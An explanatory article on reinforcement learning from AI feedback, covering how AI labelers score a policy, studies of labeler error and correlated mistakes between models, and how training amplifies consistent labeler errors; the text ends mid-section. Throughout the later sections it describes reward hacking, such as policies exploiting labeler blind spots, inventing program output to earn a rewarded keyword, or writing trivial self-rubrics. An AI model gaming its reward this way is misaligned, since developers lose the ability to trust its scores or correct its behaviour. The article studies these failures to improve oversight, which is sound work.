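# When an AI labeler cannot reliably judge the model it trains

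## How does a model get trained on another model's judgments?

In AI-feedback training, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model judges the answers of a language model in training, and those judgments serve as the reward. The judging model is called the labeler (also the judge, grader, verifier or critic), and the model in training is called the policy. Developers use the method mostly for tasks that no program can grade automatically, such as giving advice, drafting a report or declining a dangerous request gracefully. It costs far less than paying people to grade the answers. Its weakness is that a labeler that cannot reliably tell a good answer from a bad one still produces rewards, and the policy learns from them.

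A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers and, after that, train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the older form of this last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that comparisons became the usual form of feedback because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate, and because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. AI-feedback training uses the same process, but a model judges the answers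 instead of people.

### One round of training

In each round, the policy writes several answers to a prompt. The answers differ because a language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. The labeler then receives the prompt, the answers and a principle, which is a written instruction about what to prefer. A list of principles is called a constitution, and a weighted checklist for one particular prompt is called a rubric. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (unrelated to the survey of the same name) reprints a rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. One criterion requires exactly five artifacts, which almost anyone could check, but another requires engaging language that stimulates curiosity, and judging that depends entirely on the labeler's taste.

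The next step is to convert the labeler's verdicts into numerical scores. The developer can collect many verdicts before training and fit a separate preference model to them, which then scores answers during training. Alternatively, the labeler can score each answer itself during training. The algorithm then updates the model being trained, so a slightly different model writes the answers in the next round.

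### Constitutional AI

According to Lambert, the first documented large-scale use of such data was at the AI company Anthropic in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness, though they kept human labels for helpfulness. The only human guidance on harm was sixteen written principles and a few worked examples in the prompts.

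The researchers started with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful. For each of 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful content, the model wrote an answer, then criticised and rewrote it four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the rewrites and ordinary helpful answers, so that reinforcement learning would start from a model that already behaved roughly as they wanted.

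In the AI feedback stage, which came next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The labeler, which was a plain pretrained model in the basic version, received the conversation, one of the sixteen principles, and the two answers as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the probability that the labeler assigned to each letter as the label, so 70% on A counted as 0.7. This worked much better than rounding every verdict to a win or loss.

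In a variant, a helpful chat model reasoned step by step before it chose an option. It was usually almost certain of its choice, and the policy trained on these judgments learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the labeler's probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. The problem was an early sign that a labeler's habits, in this case overconfidence, can directly affect the policy.

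The labeler's 182,831 harmlessness comparisons went into one pool with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and the researchers fitted a preference model to the whole. A preference model gives every answer a score $r$. The standard way to fit it, as Liu and colleagues set out, is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

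$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the labeler has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%. Fitting finds the scores that make the labeler's recorded verdicts most probable. Because fitting uses only these verdicts, a high score means that the labeler would probably have preferred the answer to most others, but the answer may still be wrong.

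### Scoring without a preference model

A preference model learns from answers that the policy wrote at the start. As training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like those, and the scores become less trustworthy. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, call such a model "stale" and propose a direct variant that drops it. The labeler receives each new answer during training, with a request to rate it from 1 to 10. The researchers take the probability $P(i)$ that the labeler assigns to each rating $i$ and compute the weighted average:

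$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

In direct scoring, a labeler that puts 60% probability on a rating of 7 and 40% on 8 gives a score of 7.4, which is then rescaled to between −1 and 1 and used as the reward. This removes one layer of approximation, since the policy no longer learns from a model of the labeler's judgments, but it doesn't improve the labeler's ability to judge.

### How scores change the policy

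Several recent recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model being trained writes a group of answers to one question, 64 of them in DeepSeek's original experiments. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

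$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. It also caps how much any one step can improve the training objective by changing an answer's probability.

If the policy writes eight answers and the labeler accepts three (reward 1) and rejects five (reward 0), the average reward is 0.375. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.29, and each rejected one gets −0.77. If one of the three accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +1.29, the same as the two correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, however many of its answers are wrong. A labeler that finds false differences between answers is therefore worse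 than one that finds none, because it moves the policy in the wrong direction instead of only wasting the question.

To keep the policy close to the starting model, the developer keeps a frozen copy of that model and subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For each token the policy writes, the calculation compares the probabilities that the two models give it. A token whose probability has risen from 5% to 50% contributes the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, while a token whose probability has not changed contributes nothing.

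According to Liu and colleagues, a policy trained without this penalty may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. But the penalty depends only on distance, so it is the same for a move toward better answers as for an equally long move toward answers that fool the labeler. Some developers omit the penalty altogether. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, drops it to encourage exploration. An iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the frozen copy with the current policy, so the distance starts again from zero.

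### How widely developers use AI labels

Lambert describes AI feedback as a default method in post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on text. He estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent.

Some developers say they use a model's judgments to train that model or later versions of it. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it uses simple rules and test cases where a program can verify the answer. For all harder tasks, it has replaced the conventional preference model with rubrics, and the policy itself acts as the labeler. Reinforcement learning improves the model's ability to judge as well as to answer, and DeepSeek uses only a small, varied set of human annotations. Kimi, the team behind the Kimi K2 model, describes a similar arrangement,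 in which the model acts as its own critic on tasks such as research reports and receives program-verified rewards in mathematics and competitive programming. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, and that these can be used to train future versions.

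*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also lists GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the models whose developers use criteria of this kind, but cautions that developers often document the practice only partly. Outsiders therefore cannot say what share of the reward used to train a leading model comes from AI labels. Human labels are still in use, and Lambert notes that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

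### Telling progress from exploitation

To find out whether training on a labeler's verdicts has worked, experimenters need a measure that does not come from the labeler. In mathematics or programming, they can check the policy's answers against an answer key that they withhold from training. They can also use the key to compute the labeler's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts as right.

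A labeler with a low false-positive rate can still give many of its rewards to wrong answers. Suppose a policy answers 200 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the labeler accepts all 200 along with 80 of the 800 wrong answers. The labeler's false-positive rate is 10%, but 29% of the answers it rewards are wrong. This percentage rises as the questions get harder for the policy.

Reward hacking occurs when the policy's reward rises because it exploits the labeler's errors, while true quality stalls or falls. The policy need not intend this, because the update makes any rewarded pattern more likely, whatever earned the reward. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), for example, the policy writes a rubric for itself before it answers, and part of its reward depends on how well the answer satisfies that rubric. It could therefore raise its reward by writing a few trivial criteria. Bai and colleagues observed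 a milder case, in which over-trained policies began to pad their answers with stock reassurance.

Reward rises both when a model really improves and when it hacks the reward, so telling the two apart requires an outside measure such as an answer key. Developers use AI labelers mainly for tasks that have no answer key. Controlled experiments need one, so most of them use tasks with checkable answers, and any conclusions about advice or essays have to be inferred from those results.

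The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but bias does not. If a labeler has a blind spot, a kind of question or answer on which it consistently errs in one direction, its labels push the model the same wrong way every time that kind comes up. Collecting more labels from the same labeler does not correct this.

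### The problem when the labeler is no better than the policy

Write $q$ for the true quality of an answer, $r$ for the labeler's score on the same scale, and $e$ for the labeler's error, so that

$$r = q + e$$

Training raises the average of $r$, since it has no access to $q$ alone. As long as the easiest way to a higher score is a better answer, $q$ rises. But if the policy can more easily produce answers with a large positive $e$ than better answers, $e$ rises instead. The size of this risk depends partly on the capability gap, the difference in skill between labeler and policy on the task. Researchers measure the gap in parameter count (the size of the model), the share of problems each model solves, or Elo ratings from head-to-head contests, and these measures can disagree.

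The labeler may be stronger than the model it trains, equal to it, or weaker. In the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, Google's PaLM 2 Large provided the labels for a policy built on the smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The researchers also tried an Extra-Small labeler, and in one experiment the labeler was the same checkpoint the policy started from. Human raters still preferred the policies trained this way to the untrained baseline. A developer whose new model outperforms every model available to judge it has only weaker labelers to use.

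These positions can change during a single run. A frozen labeler doesn't improve as the policy does, so a policy that starts out equal to its labeler may finish ahead. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer suffice to supervise the current policy, and tests retraining it on the policy's fresh answers, mixed with 10% of older data. Retraining makes the labeler familiar with the answers it now has to judge, but whether it also gets better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones depends on where the new labels come from.

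Bai and colleagues hoped that AI could supervise very capable AI, provided that the supervisor's capability grows in proportion to that of the model it supervises and the supervisor remains aligned with the intended goals. Alignment is harder to verify, because the labeler is itself a trained model and often a predecessor of the policy. Suppose an early labeler consistently rated confidently worded answers as more likely to be correct. The model trained on its verdicts would write more confidently, and if that model became the next labeler, it might well favour the same wording in others. An engineer who later noticed the fault could correct the current labeler without correcting the verdicts that first produced the fault, perhaps several generations back.

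## How well can a labeler judge answers it could not have written?

A labeler can sometimes recognise a good answer that it could not have written. It can usually do this on tasks where checking an answer takes much less skill than producing one, so on those tasks a model that is no better than the policy can still supply useful rewards. On many other tasks, the labeler has to solve the problem before it can tell whether the policy has, so its verdicts become unreliable at about the point where its own answers do. Researchers have measured this unreliability by having models grade fixed sets of answers, without any training.

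### When checking is easier than solving

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. Some of the work that developers give language models is also easier to check than to do. A reader can follow a short proof line by line without having had the idea behind it, and if the proof is in a formal language, a program can verify every step. A labeler that can run code can test a function, although the tests only cover the inputs that somebody thought to include.

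*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes labelers that carry out explicit checks from passive ones, which turn an answer $x$ and a fixed context $C$ directly into a verdict:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

The labeler can compare the answer with a test result or a worked solution if the context includes one. If it has only the question, it has to rely on what it learned in training.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes an accounting problem whose answer a labeler can check only by working it out. A company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each March, and the question is how the lease affects its accounts for 2023. Telephones are low-value assets, which the accounting standard exempts from its general rule, so the company can spread the payments evenly over the lease. They total $21,000, or $10,500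 a year, and the nine months from April to December come to $7,875. A labeler that doesn't know about the exemption can't confirm this figure, and might well prefer a tidy calculation under the general rule.

Accepting an answer also takes more knowledge than rejecting one. A labeler can reject an answer after spotting a single mistake, such as a sum that doesn't add up, but to accept an answer it has to be confident that there are no mistakes, including kinds it was never taught to recognize. Gaps in its knowledge are therefore likely to lead it to accept wrong answers.

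### Grading questions that the labeler got wrong

The lease problem is one of 160 questions that financial professionals wrote for Krumdick and colleagues, spending about an hour on each question and its full reference answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers. The professionals who wrote the finance questions also marked the answers to them, and they marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

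Five of the models then acted as labelers. In the pairwise task, the labeler saw one right and one wrong answer to a question and had to pick the right one. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the labeler changed its choice. In the single-answer task, which is closer to assigning a reward, the labeler marked one answer correct or incorrect. The researchers could compare each labeler's grading of a question with its own earlier attempt at it.

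They measured agreement with the human experts by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.30 means 65% agreement. In the pairwise task, Krumdick and colleagues obtained these values:

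| Labeler | Questions it had answered correctly, no reference | Questions it had answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, own answer as reference | Answered wrongly, expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

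Every labeler was much worse at judging answers to questions it had got wrong itself, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. The single-answer results were lower still. Without a reference, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.61 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.13 on those it had got wrong.

The labelers' main problem on the questions they missed was not having the right answer. Those questions are also harder, which might make their answers harder for anyone to grade, but most of the agreement came back when the labelers graded the same answers with an expert's reference in front of them. Yi's score of 0.31 in the first column shows that being able to answer a question doesn't guarantee good grading.

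The reference answer has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the labelers' overall kappa was 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake. The labelers did worse with a subtly wrong reference than with one from an unrelated question (0.50), because they used the subtly wrong one to reject right answers. The researchers also checked the GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

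A developer without an answer key might ask the labeler to write its own reference answer before grading. On questions the labeler had got wrong, this lowered pairwise agreement for four of the five models. Most of the differences were within the margin of error, and in the single-answer task a labeler's own reference sometimes helped a little, so the safest conclusion is that self-written references don't solve the problem.

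These models all date from 2024, and newer ones would answer more of the questions. That would move the boundary between questions a labeler can and cannot grade, but a policy at the same level would also face harder questions. The study also covers only questions with a definite answer, mostly from one profession. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) provides weaker evidence from law. Three models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another model's marks diverged substantially from those of the human examiners.

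### Making the same mistakes

If the labeler and the policy each get 70% of questions right, the labeler could still catch many of the policy's mistakes, provided that it fails on different questions or gives different wrong answers. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how many the labeler would catch.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, whose questions have three wrong options each, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

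Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, since some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to pick them. A mistake in the answer key would also count as a shared error when both models were right. Neither point makes the labeler much more reliable, because if it favors the same wrong option as the policy, it will accept that option, whatever the reason.

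Related models shared more errors. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6. Two Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the HELM questions they both missed; one was apparently built by adding vision to a close relative of the other. A labeler that is an earlier copy of the policy may therefore share many of the policy's errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

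Kim and colleagues also tried the most accurate model from each provider as a labeler, using its answers as the answer key. Each labeler overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

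If a labeler accepts an answer only when it matches the labeler's own, the false-positive rate is the chance that the labeler is also wrong on a question the policy misses, multiplied by the chance that the two wrong answers match. If the labeler is wrong on half of those questions and the two wrong answers match 60% of the time, the rate is 30%. If they match 97% of the time, it is 48.5%.

Real labelers usually read an answer and judge it instead of comparing it with one of their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a more refined measure of similarity. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. For example, two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. An existing measure, error consistency, corrects for this, but it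 counts two different wrong answers as agreement, even though a labeler that makes a different mistake from the policy will probably reject the policy's answer.

Their measure, called CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

To find the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$, the researchers take the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, multiply them together, add up the products for each question and average over all questions. This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two imaginary models that are equally accurate but independent, and that spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. With $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the average probability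 that each model gives to the right option, and $k$ options per question,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

Suppose that each question has four options and both models give the right one a 70% probability on average. Independent models would agree 52% of the time. If these two agree 70% of the time, CAPA is 0.18 divided by 0.48, or 0.375. A CAPA of zero would mean that they agree no more often than their accuracy implies.

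Goel and colleagues tested 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, each in two forms. They used the multiple-choice form to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to nine labelers. The models also answered in free text, and the labelers marked those answers right or wrong without an answer key. All nine labelers gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation could arise because good models resemble good labelers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the labeler, but remained statistically significant for all nine. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice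 form.

Like Kim and colleagues, they found that errors become more alike as models improve. A more capable labeler from another company therefore makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes are still not independent of the policy's. Dung and Mai (2025) show how much independence can matter in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures always coincide.

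The extreme case of similarity is a model that grades its own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that labelers on average accepted more wrong answers when the answers were their own, and that the difference was largest when they had no reference or had written the reference themselves. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, however, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics and coding tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models prefer their own outputs mainly because those outputs are better. The preference is harmful when the model's own answer is wrong, and a developer needs an answer key to identify those cases.

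### The same labeler on easier and harder questions

In the previous section's example, 29% of the rewarded answers were wrong, although the labeler accepted only 10% of wrong answers. A less accurate hypothetical labeler might accept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the policy answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, this labeler accepts 480 right answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted answers are right. If the questions are harder and the policy answers only 200 correctly, the labeler accepts 160 right answers and 240 of the 800 wrong ones, so only 40% of the accepted answers are right.

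In general, if the policy is right with probability $b$, and the labeler accepts right answers at rate $t$ and wrong answers at rate $f$, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

The table adds a third case, in which the policy answers 90% of the questions correctly.

| Policy's true accuracy | Answers the labeler accepts | Accepted answers that are right | Verdicts that are correct |
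|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 72% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 75% | 96% | 79% |

The last column, which is how people usually report a labeler's accuracy, hardly changes while the share of accepted answers that are right more than doubles. A developer who validated this labeler on easy questions would get little warning of what happens on hard ones. The labeler also overrates weak policies and underrates strong ones, as Kim and colleagues found in real models.

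The example assumes that the two acceptance rates stay fixed. The results of Krumdick and colleagues suggest that the labeler would probably also get worse on harder questions, so the real decline could be steeper. Even at 40%, though, a right answer is more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one, so training on these verdicts may still work.

A developer who knew both rates could correct for them. But according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat a labeler's verdicts as the truth or apply rules of thumb such as asking several times. The rates can also change with the wording of the request. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that labelers that gave a verdict before writing a critique accepted more of the answers that met a criterion, but also more of those that didn't. It also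 found that more accurate judgments did not always train better policies.

### How many human labels can a labeler save?

Experts can label a few hundred of a new policy's answers at considerable expense, while an AI labeler can label a million cheaply. To estimate the policy's accuracy, a developer can use the experts' labels to measure the AI labeler's bias and then subtract it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the labeler is no more accurate than the policy, this method can at best halve the number of expert labels needed, however many labels the AI supplies.

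The plan works as follows. Let $v$ be the labeler's verdict on an answer and $s$ the expert's, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With $N$ answers that only the labeler has marked and $n$ that both have marked, the corrected estimate of the policy's accuracy is

$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - v_j)$$

The invented labeler in the table accepts 75% of the answers of a policy that is 90% accurate. The second term would be about 15 points, which would bring the estimate back to 90%. But the developer has to estimate those 15 points from the small sample that the experts marked. Extra verdicts from the labeler make only the first term more precise.

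The proof has two steps. Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method can do better than an optimally weighted version of this estimate. What it can save depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the labeler's verdicts and the experts'. At best, $n$ expert labels are worth $\tau n$, where

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then look for the highest correlation that a labeler can reach if its verdicts are correct no more often than the policy's answers. The policy's accuracy and the labeler's error rates on right and wrong answers describe the whole situation. Using calculus, they find that $\rho^2$ never exceeds one half for any possible combination of these three numbers, which limits $\tau$ to 2.

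For example, if the policy gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, a labeler that is no more accurate makes at least 100 wrong verdicts. With 100 errors, its verdicts are most informative if it rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Even then, a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. For this labeler $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and $\tau$ is 1.8, and $\tau$ approaches 2 as the policy's accuracy approaches 100%. On the same policy, the labeler in the table has a $\tau$ of only about 1.14, so it saves the developer roughly one expert label in eight.

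The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the experts mark a random sample, and that the labeler's verdicts are correct at least half the time. It also compares the labeler's accuracy at judging with the policy's accuracy at answering, which is a fair comparison of skill only if the two tasks are about equally hard.

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, $\tau$ stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Reporting probabilities instead of plain verdicts made the labeler more valuable, but $\tau$ still stayed below 2 for policies near or above the labeler's level.

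Even a quite accurate labeler can rank models badly. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but as a labeler it badly scrambled the order of the ten best models on that test. In theory the order can reverse completely. Suppose the questions have two options, and several models answer correctly every question the labeler does, plus some that it gets wrong. Each additional right answer contradicts the labeler and counts as a mistake, so the best model comes last. Random errors do much less harm. In another experiment, an artificial labeler gave the correct label only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, yet it preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

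The limit applies to measuring a policy, so the policy may still learn something from the same verdicts. But a developer whose model is better than its labeler still needs at least about half as many expert labels as it would without the labeler to find out how good the model is. Dorner and colleagues point out that the result applies equally to poorly instructed crowdworkers. The limit loosens when the labeler is better than the policy, and a labeler that makes half as many errors could reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to a factor of four. The limit can also fail for a labeler weaker than the policy if judging is much easier than the task, or if the developer has enough data to train a specialised labeler.

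## How does reinforcement learning magnify a labeler's errors?

Reinforcement learning magnifies a labeler's consistent error if the policy sometimes writes answers that trigger it. Each update makes accepted answers more likely, including those accepted by mistake, so the policy collects more rewards for them in the next round. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers contain a flaw that the labeler accepts, and each update multiplies that share by 1.05. After 50 updates, the flaw appears in about 23% of the answers, although the labeler is no worse than at the start. The grading studies in the previous section could not have detected this growth, because they tested labelers on fixed sets of answers.

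Random errors, by contrast, mostly just slow training down. If the labeler accepts some wrong answers purely by chance, those answers have nothing in common for the policy to repeat.

### Random errors

Suppose a labeler accepts right answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, whatever the answers look like. On average a right answer then earns a reward of $t$ and a wrong one a reward of $f$. The difference between them is known as Youden's index:

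$$J = t - f$$

The hypothetical labeler in the previous section, which accepted 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, has a $J$ of 0.5. Right answers still have an advantage over wrong ones, but it is half as large as it would be with a perfect labeler.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. In their simplified model, $p$ is the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are wrong, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The share of wrong answers changes at the rate

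$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Here $t$ is time. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and a lower $J$ only slows this down. If $J$ is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The equation implies that a policy that never answers a prompt correctly can't start to learn it, since $1-p$ is then zero. Rad and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. Its accuracy rose when $J$ was above roughly zero and fell when $J$ was below that, as the equation predicts.

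Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error a policy can tolerate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short programming problems, with unit tests supplying the correct rewards. In the main experiment, they picked groups of answers at random and inverted every test result in those groups, which reverses the sign of every advantage. When 20% of groups are inverted, the average advantage is 80% minus 20%, or 60%, of its true value. The policy trained at that error rate finished within one percentage point of the score reached with clean rewards. At 30% the loss was about two points, and at 40% it was much larger. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

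Inverting the results of individual answers did more damage than inverting those of whole groups at the same rate, although the comparison is based on few runs. One likely reason is that inverting one answer's results can make equally good answers appear to differ in quality, which inverting the whole group's results cannot do.

This tolerance has limits. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) showed that when training includes a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model, random errors also lower the final result. The errors weaken the reward for improving, but the penalty stays the same, so the policy settles at a worse point. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes some of the earlier evidence for tolerance, arguing that a set of training labels that were supposed to be wrong included correct ones.

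Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that accounting for the kind of error resolves most of the apparent contradictions. One experiment put the model's own wrong answers in the answer key, and the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was. A labeler that shares the policy's mistakes, as the related models in the previous section did, would probably make errors of this kind.

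The survey also describes a result that the theory does not explain. Random rewards have a $J$ of zero, but they raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model's training data may have included the test questions. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so this uncertainty affects much of the field's evidence.

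### Errors that the policy can repeat

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task on which a program can check every answer. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with correct rewards. The researchers then built specific errors into the checking program, so they knew exactly when it was wrong.

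Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. Consistently rejecting correct answers had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections. For instance, when the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Checkers that consistently accepted wrong answers did more harm. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything the policy wrote, so the answers in a group no longer differed in reward and learning stopped early. In another, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word, even if the arithmetic was wrong. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

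The two words had such different effects because each came with a different way of answering. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and usually still did the arithmetic. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a computer program, which it could not run, and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage. They take all the answers that contain a pattern, calculate the advantage each would have received from a perfect checker, and average the results:

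$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^*$$

$S$ is the set of answers with the pattern, and $A_i^*$ is the true advantage of answer $i$. A positive $C$ means answers with the pattern are right more often than the others. When the researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases, common phrases with a negative $C$ caused accuracy to collapse. Common phrases with a positive $C$ usually made accuracy level off too early. Rare phrases with a negative $C$ tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

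The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues modified the checker that accepted nearby answers so that it accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer, either too high or too low. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more damage, probably because it pushed the policy's estimates in one direction.

A consistent error can also do little harm if the policy has no general way to trigger it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies unit tests that accept the same wrong programs for a task throughout training. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests raised the training reward by more than eight points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and that the rewards for wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually of no use on the next.

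### Which flaw grows first?

Before the policy can learn a flaw, it has to write an answer that contains the flaw and the labeler has to accept that answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

$$E = N \, \hat{p} \, f$$

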